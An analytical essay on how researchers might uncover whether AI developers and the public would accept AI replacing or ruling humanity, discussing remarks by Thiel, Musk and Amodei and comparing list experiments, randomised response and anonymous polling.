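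The employee's comparison with extinction reveals little about how good he thinks AI rule would be, because almost any future in which people live comfortably is better than one in which they all die. Asking him to rank AI rule against a future that humans run well would show which he prefers, and a hypothetical gamble could show by how much. Suppose he can choose either benevolent AI rule for certain or a gamble with probability *p* of a good human-run future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. The researcher varies *p* until the employee finds the two options equally good. If extinction counts as 0 and the human-run future as 1, AI rule is worth *p* to him.

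If he would gamble at 60 per cent, he thinks AI rule loses 40 per cent of what makes the human future better than extinction. If he would gamble only at 99 per cent, he thinks it loses almost nothing, and his regret is mild. His remark to Teslo is compatible with both. But someone who hates any risk of extinction will also insist on a high *p*, even if he dislikes AI rule. A respondent may also replace the stated probabilities with his own, as the trolley experiments suggest.

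### Peter Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the investor Peter Thiel was interviewed on *Interesting Times*, the podcast of the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. After asking about people in AI who hope to create a successor species or to merge minds with machines, Douthat said, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel hesitated and said he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel replied that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

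He then said that he would also like us to solve our problems radically. He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural human body into an immortal one, and complained that the changes people usually argue about are far too small. He also criticized transhumanism from a Christian perspective, saying that it changes only the body when people need to transform their souls as well.

Clips of the hesitation spread widely online, and anyone who saw only those would have missed the "yes". But the "yes" is hard to interpret without what came after it. Thiel may count immortal, transformed people as part of the human race, and if so, he could want the human race to survive and also want every ordinary human body to disappear. Nothing in the exchange, including his hesitation, shows that he wants AI systems to replace people. Douthat had just raised two different futures, and a careful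 person might pause to work out which one the question was about.

Thiel answered Douthat's simpler follow-up, but the question left open what would count as surviving. Douthat could have asked Thiel to suppose that nobody can become immortal and choose between a future of ordinary humans and a future of machines. He could also have asked whether people who refuse to be transformed should be able to keep having children for as long as they like. These questions would distinguish someone who wants better lives for humans from someone who wants humans gone, a distinction that Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides.

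*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk recently repeated his view that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", and that he has backed technology to boost the human brain with machines so that people keep an advantage. The comparison to pets is a forecast, and the technology is a way to avoid that outcome. Musk evidently sees some reason to avoid it, but his remarks don't show how bad he thinks living like a pet would be, or whether he would mind if humans then died out.

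### Our children and our betters

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children", and wrote in *Robot* (1999) that humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Moravec answers the question, since he plainly accepts replacement, but the word "children" can help other people avoid it by suggesting approval without making clear what is being approved. Parents who are glad that their children will outlive them would not usually be glad if those children took over the house while they were still living in it.

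A researcher can replace the word with the facts it might stand for, such as that humans made the AIs or that the AIs remember us fondly, and then remove those facts one at a time, as with the features in the seven questions. If a respondent would be just as happy with machines from another star, his view didn't depend on the AIs being related to us. A respondent who would be appalled wants something of humanity to continue, and a company's AI might or might not provide that.

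Another way to avoid the question is to assume that more intelligent AIs must be morally better. According to Mills, Amodei and others think that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even wrong for people to keep control. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, and say that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

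The comparison works for driving because the passenger still chooses where to go, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. A government also has to choose which goals to pursue. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so an AI might run a country very capably in pursuit of a terrible goal. Some philosophers disagree because they think a clever enough mind would discover what is right and act on it. Their view is a forecast about AIs, and a respondent who approves only because he accepts it should have no difficulty saying that clever, callous successors would be a disaster.

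People who dislike AI can do the reverse. Ruth might insist that machines ruling the world would have to be cruel, which lets her avoid saying what she thinks of kind ones. She should get the same follow-up question as Karl.

### Amodei's rejection of handover

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that executives at other companies objected to the idea, which she described as common at Anthropic, that superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people "will — and in many cases should" safely hand over authority. "Will" is a forecast and "should" is a value judgement, and an employee could accept one without the other. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but people "don't always think it's good".

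Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a long post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will to AI, and said that a constant theme of his essays was the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. He wrote that people should not trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

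Amodei's denial that he wants to surrender free will reveals little by itself, since hardly anyone would say yes to a question worded like that. But *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". His comparison with autocracy works like a conditional question, because he supposes that the AI would govern more efficiently and still objects.

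Amodei said his view of automating particular tasks was mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write whole programs is "clearly desirable in many cases". He also accepted that some uses of AI may need to slow down or stop to limit job disruption, and that AI's role in building more powerful AI may need limits. *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the post, includes his point that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better, so that they still understand and control what matters.

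Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews that supported him, but BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI are 'absurd'* (2026) notes that he did not address the remarks that prompted the suspicion. The table sorts the remarks Mills collected.

| Amodei's earlier remark | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| When lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI (February 2026) | A value judgement about particular tasks |
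| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | A policy that depends on what adversaries do |
| AI systems will lead research projects and order humans around (November 2024) | A forecast |
| AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans (2024) | A description of one possible economy |
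| People will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would decide better | A value judgement that supposes AI would decide better |

None of these remarks is a claim that people should permanently give up control of their future. The one about distributing resources comes closest, because a system that decides everybody's income has a great deal of political power, even if its work is called a task. Amodei mentioned that the distribution could derive from human values, but that leaves open whether people could change it later. The boundary between governing and performing tasks is therefore the weakest part of his reply. If AI systems did all the tasks on which a government depends, the humans in charge might only give formal approval to the results.

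Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from the "much more explicit statements" of other Anthropic leaders. He also relies on the view's popularity among effective altruists, who are influential at the company. People often share their colleagues' views, so this is some evidence about Amodei, but it is better evidence about the colleagues. Anthropic's senior staff also differ in what they say. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, has also disavowed what Ball calls the "silent consensus" for handover.

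Mowshowitz says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements, as far as he knows. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, and he doubts it had full corporate approval. The denial alone proves little, because Anthropic had gone public six days earlier and most Americans dislike the idea of an AI-run future, so Amodei had good reason to reject handover whether or not he secretly favoured it. His consistency matters because he had less reason to say such things years ago, when fewer people were asking.

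### When a plan is evidence of what someone wants

Critics often infer AI developers' values from their actions rather than their statements. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's "revealed strategy" as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pausing to use its lead for alignment research, and then going on to superintelligence and gambling on a "pivotal act", a decisive step meant to make the world safe. Williams gives a different account of the same company. Even an accurate account of the strategy may not show what the strategists want.

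People who dislike handover might follow the same plan as people who want it. Mowshowitz thinks that the alternatives, other than not building superintelligent AI, are either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep humans in control by monitoring AIs and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz calls the industry's position "The Plan is No Plan". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise said in September that the company had no plan yet.

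A plan is evidence of a value only if people without that value would be less likely to adopt it. Take the middle of Teslo's rough guess, and suppose that 35 per cent of a group of developers want handover. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those who want it would work on superintelligence. If the other developers think there is no alternative, perhaps 60 per cent of them would work on it too. The share of people working on superintelligence who want handover is then:

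(0.35 × 0.9) ÷ (0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.6) = 45%

Learning that someone works on superintelligence raises the probability that he wants handover only from 35 to 45 per cent. Now suppose everybody knows of a workable way to keep humans in charge without building superintelligence, so that only 10 per cent of those who dislike handover would still work on it. The same calculation then raises the probability to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why Mowshowitz's argument weakens Williams's. If no stable alternative exists, a company's plan is weak evidence of whether its leaders want handover.

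The reply is that nobody has to build superintelligence. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would first decide whether to build it, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Lovely asked him whether any country's public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour, or for letting AI improve itself. These questions are good challenges to Amodei's claim to respect democracy, but answering them means forecasting a vote. Lovely could have learned about Amodei's values by asking whether he would stop if the public voted no.

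An answer to that question might still reflect a forecast, because Amodei could fear that a less careful company would keep building. So the question should stipulate that every other developer has verifiably stopped. Anyone who would still keep building wants something that superintelligence would bring. That might be cures for diseases rather than AI rule, and another question could separate the two by offering the cures without the loss of control.

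The optional features of a plan are better evidence of what its makers want than the plan itself. If a company could give an AI revocable authority but made the authority permanent for no practical benefit, its leaders probably wanted it to be permanent. Similarly, if Amodei accepted large losses to keep humans supervising the development of new models, that would be fairly strong evidence that he values human control, or at least fears what would happen without it.

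Readers can make the opposite mistake and infer a forecast from a preference. In a discussion of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, one commenter said the evidence was consistent with Amodei believing in superintelligence but preferring not to use it to reshape society rapidly. Another replied that nobody could coherently hold both that belief and that preference. But a person can coherently expect a technology to be able to transform the world and want people to use it slowly. Whether people will use it slowly is a separate forecast.

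One follow-up question would clarify Amodei's view more than collecting more of his old quotations. He objects to AI government partly because it would be illegitimate, but a public could vote for it. An interviewer could ask him to suppose that everyone was confident the AI was aligned, that a large majority freely chose to give it permanent control, and that humans could have governed themselves well without it. Calling this a terrible idea would show that he objects to handover itself, while accepting it would show that his objection was to handover without consent. Everything he wrote in November is compatible with either answer.

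### When refusing is reasonable

Respondents are sometimes right to refuse the question. "Should humans surrender their free will to AI?" is loaded, because it describes the outcome in words that nobody could endorse. "Would a world run by AI be good?" is incomplete, because it leaves out whether any humans are still alive. A scenario can also contradict itself, for example if its AIs are unfailingly kind but killed everybody who got in their way. Pointing out such flaws helps the researcher. Respondents who truly have no opinion should also be able to say so.

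The best way to test whether an objection is an evasion is to fix the flaw and ask again. If a respondent objects that the scenario doesn't say whether humans consented, she should be able to answer once the researcher adds that they did. If she then objects that it doesn't mention animals, she may be evading the question, or she may care about animals. After two or three repairs, the researcher can ask her to write the best scenario she can in which AI replaces humanity and compare it with a good human future, so that she can't object to what someone else left out. If she still refuses, the researcher should ask why and record a refusal rather than a middling score.

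A survey could also test whether people object to hypotheticals in general or only to awkward ones. Ruth might condemn a world in which cruel machines have enslaved everyone but dismiss a world of kind machines as too fanciful to discuss, even though both are equally far from anything she has seen. The survey could describe the two worlds in equal detail and show each to a random half of its sample. If 5 per cent refused to rate the cruel machines and 25 per cent refused to rate the kind ones, a general dislike of hypotheticals could explain only about 5 of those 25 points.

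The other 20 points would not all be evasion, because some people may find kind machines harder to believe in. The researcher could ask those who refused how likely it is that machines could ever be kind. People who say it is quite likely, but still won't say whether a world run by such machines would be bad, are the most likely to be keeping their judgement to themselves.

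## Indirect survey methods for views people may not state

A researcher can see when a respondent refuses to answer, but a lie is harder to spot. If a pollster asked Karl whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, he might say no to avoid sounding like a monster, and the pollster would count him with Ruth.

Blair, Coppock and Moor argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) that people misreport a sensitive view only when four conditions hold. They have someone in mind as they answer, believe this person could learn or guess their answer, think the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer if they don't give it. This person may be an interviewer, an employer or the respondent himself. An engineer at an AI company could easily meet all four conditions, since she might lose her job if a remark about human extinction leaked.

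Social pressure can also make a view look more common than it is. Blair and colleagues note that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. At the symposium Samuel attended, the audience applauded the idea of humans stepping aside, so a guest with doubts had some reason to keep quiet. Other people claim views they don't hold because they enjoy shocking a pollster. False denials and false claims can cancel out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers would accept AI replacing humans, but 20 of them deny it, and 20 others claim to accept it because their friends admire the view. A direct question would still give the correct figure of 5 per cent, despite 40 false answers.

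### A list experiment on replacing humanity

A list experiment lets people reveal how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The researcher randomly divides the sample into two groups and gives the first group four harmless statements:

> How many of these statements do you agree with? Please do not say which.
>
> - Governments should allow self-driving taxis.
> - Schools should ban AI chatbots.
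> - Schools should teach every pupil to use AI chatbots.
> - No computer will ever write a great novel.

The first group sees four harmless statements, and the second sees the same four plus a fifth: "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity." People are assigned to the groups at random, so the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. If the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 1.95, the difference of 0.05 means that about 5 per cent of people agree with the fifth statement.

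The list includes the two statements about schools because few people will agree with both or reject both. Most counts will therefore fall in the middle, which protects respondents and makes the averages less noisy. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro similarly paired union dues payments with donations to the Tea Party, a conservative movement.

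The phrase "replace humanity" is as vague here as in any other question. The researcher could fix this by first describing a scenario to both groups, then using "The world I just read about would be as good as one run by humans" as the fifth statement.

### What can go wrong with a list

The method assumes that people count the fifth statement honestly and that its presence does not change their answers to the other four. The second assumption could easily fail here, because someone who has just read about AI replacing humanity may feel less friendly towards self-driving taxis. If one person in twenty stopped counting one of the other four statements for this reason, the method would estimate a true figure of 5 per cent as zero.

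A list also doesn't hide the views of people who agree with all or none of the statements. If someone agrees with all five, answering "five" would reveal that she accepts replacement, so she may say "four" instead.

As in an ordinary poll, careless respondents make a rare view look more common. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements (from 0 to 4) and 2.5 on a list of five. One remedy is to give the group with four statements a fifth that almost nobody would agree with, so both lists are the same length.

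### Why lists need so many people

The harmless statements hide each person's view by adding noise, and the researcher needs a large sample to average it out. If *s* is the standard deviation of the counts (roughly, how far they typically are from the average) and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(*s*² ÷ *n* + *s*² ÷ *n*) = *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 2 ÷ 0.025² = 3,200 people in each group, or 6,400 altogether. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 4.9 points either way, which is barely small enough to distinguish a 5 per cent minority from none.

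A list experiment the size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, would have a margin of error of about 7.4 points, so a result of 5 per cent could mean anything from zero to about 12 per cent. A direct question would have a margin of 0.8 points if everyone answered truthfully. List experiments on uncommon experiences run into this problem. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* used one to estimate how many people had personally suffered such violence. The estimate was 2.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.4 to 10.2.

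Blair and colleagues calculate that when half the population holds a view, list estimates typically have about 14 times the variance of direct estimates, so a list survey would need 28,000 people to match a direct survey of 2,000. When only 5 per cent hold the view and list answers have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 84, because direct answers vary little when nearly everybody says the same thing.

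A less biased method can therefore still give a worse estimate. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the break-even point for a survey of 1,000 people at a bias of 5.6 points, below which a direct question will typically be closer to the truth than a list experiment. If 5 per cent of people accept replacement and all of them lie, a direct question gives 0 per cent, an error of 5 points, so it would still typically be closer. With 2,000 people the break-even point falls to 3.9 points, and roughly four-fifths of that 5 per cent would have to lie before a list experiment became the better choice.

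Researchers can make list experiments more precise. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements, and chance decides which list includes the sensitive one. This halves the variance, but with AI Impacts' sample the margin of error would still be about 5.3 points. Another design asks everyone directly first and uses the list only for people who don't admit to the view, which Blair and colleagues say has reduced the variance by 12 to 50 per cent. A survey of the general public could also use a larger sample. With 12,000 people, the size of Blue Rose's earlier survey, an ordinary list experiment would have a margin of about 3.6 points. Finding even 6,400 AI developers willing to answer would be much harder.

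### Randomised response

Randomised response hides people's answers behind a private coin toss or die roll. In the original version, which *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* describes, the die decides whether someone responds to a statement or to its opposite. A simpler version tells some people what to say. Suppose each respondent rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The researcher then calculates:

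share who accept replacement = (share who said yes − share told to say yes) ÷ (1 − share told to say yes − share told to say no)

If 20 per cent of people say yes, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.167) ÷ (1 − 0.167 − 0.167) = 5 per cent. With 2,778 people, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, much smaller than for a list experiment with the same number of people.

A "yes" still reveals a little about the respondent. If the true share is 5 per cent, someone who says yes has about a 21 per cent chance of holding the view. People may also refuse to say yes when the die roll requires it, because it feels like admitting to a view they don't hold. If one in five of those required to say yes refused, only 16.7 per cent of the sample would say yes, and the estimate would be zero instead of 5 per cent.

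*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) gives reasons like these for choosing list experiments over randomised response: randomised response is harder to run online, people trust it less, and some don't follow the instructions.

### Do these methods get closer to the truth?

Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. The list experiments gave figures about 3.5 percentage points higher on average when researchers expected people to hide something, while direct questions gave figures about 12 points higher when researchers expected people to overclaim. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points. For prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, the average gaps were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

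The results for prejudice are perhaps the most relevant to successionism, because they also concern opinions that many people condemn. They suggest that respondents may be more candid than expected. But the review can't show that either method was right, because nobody knows the true figure for most of these subjects. Blair and colleagues also think 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

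A few studies have tested these methods against a known truth. Rosenfeld and colleagues telephoned people who had voted in Mississippi in 2011 and asked how they had voted on an anti-abortion amendment. Haber, Harling and colleagues questioned 483 South Africans whose HIV test records they could check (*List randomization for eliciting HIV status and sexual behaviors in rural KwaZulu-Natal*, 2018). Höglinger and Jann let people in an online survey win $2 by claiming to have correctly predicted a die roll, then asked whether they had been honest (*More is not always better*, 2018). The researchers could not see the predictions, but only a sixth should have been right by chance, so they could work out how many people had cheated.

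| What people had to report | True share | Direct question | List | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting against the amendment | 65% | 40% | 44% | 63% |
| Being HIV-negative | 32% | 47% | 56% | – |
| Refusing an HIV test | 15% | 13% | 55% | – |
| Cheating in the dice game | About 25% | Under 5% | – | Under 5% |

The Mississippi figures are simple estimates that leave out people who gave no usable answer. Using more elaborate models, Rosenfeld and colleagues put the average error across counties at about 24 points for the direct question, 15 for the list and 4 for randomised response. However, their list failed a statistical test of its assumptions. Some people also seem not to have tossed the coin properly, since 65 per cent of those who reported a practice toss said heads. Correcting for this lowers the randomised-response estimate from 63 to about 55 per cent, which is still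 closer to the true figure than the estimate from the direct question.

The South African list did worse than direct questions on both subjects. Haber and colleagues suspect the procedure was hard to understand or carry out. Their comparison group also answered the harmless statements one at a time instead of counting them, so any counting mistakes in the list group would not have cancelled out.

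Only about 10 per cent of the people who cheated in Höglinger and Jann's game admitted it when asked directly, and the forced-answer version of randomised response did no better. This result is the more worrying one for a survey of AI developers, who would probably answer online too. Developers should find the instructions easy, but they might not trust them.

Höglinger and Jann also tried the crosswise model, in which people see the sensitive question beside an unrelated one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February. They report only whether their two answers match. This raised the estimated share of cheaters who admitted it to nearly 30 per cent, but about 11 per cent of honest players were also counted as cheaters. With those error rates, a 5 per cent minority of successionists would appear to be about 12 per cent, most of whom wouldn't hold the view. *Nothing but the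 truth?* also warns that such false positives inflate estimates when the true share is very low.

All these checks used independently verifiable facts, such as votes and test results. No record shows who would accept the end of humanity, so researchers could not check a survey about AI successors this way.

### Plain anonymity

A simpler alternative is to ask directly but keep the answers private. Blair and colleagues recommend considering secret ballots and questionnaires that people complete alone, because these can reduce bias without adding noise. These methods work best when respondents worry about an interviewer or someone else in the room, since researchers may still be able to trace the answers later.

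Anonymity doesn't make everyone honest. In Höglinger and Jann's anonymous survey, most of the cheats denied cheating. They also describe an earlier study that checked what university alumni said about their poor grades against the university's records. False denials were most common when an interviewer telephoned, but remained common online.

AI developers probably most need protection from their employers. An independent pollster could send everyone the same link, collect no names and publish no results for individual companies. It should also avoid asking for job title, age and office together, because those details could identify someone in a small team. I don't expect these steps to stop people who enjoy provocation, but a list experiment might deter some of them, since nobody can see which statement they chose.

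### Uses on AI, and what a group estimate leaves out

No researcher seems to have used a list experiment or randomised response to measure attitudes to AI, let alone to AI replacing humanity. The closest studies measure behaviour. Nguyen and Goto (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, 2024) found that a list experiment gave an estimate of AI-assisted cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates almost three times as high as a direct question did. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026) asked 504 people directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study on the survey platform Prolific, and gave another 1,996 a double list experiment.

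*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used lists to study the attitudes of three language models. Adding the statement that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified raised the average number of statements each model agreed with. The study did not measure the views of the people who build such models.

Even a perfect list experiment would estimate only the share of a group that holds a view. It could show that 5 per cent of a company's staff would accept human extinction, but not which ones, so it could not settle whether Williams is right to doubt Amodei. It also could not supply the individual valuations that the regression described earlier needs. Differences between groups are even harder to estimate. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the gap exceeds about 20 percentage points. If 2 per cent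 of the public and 15 per cent of AI developers would accept replacement, an experiment of that size would probably miss the difference.
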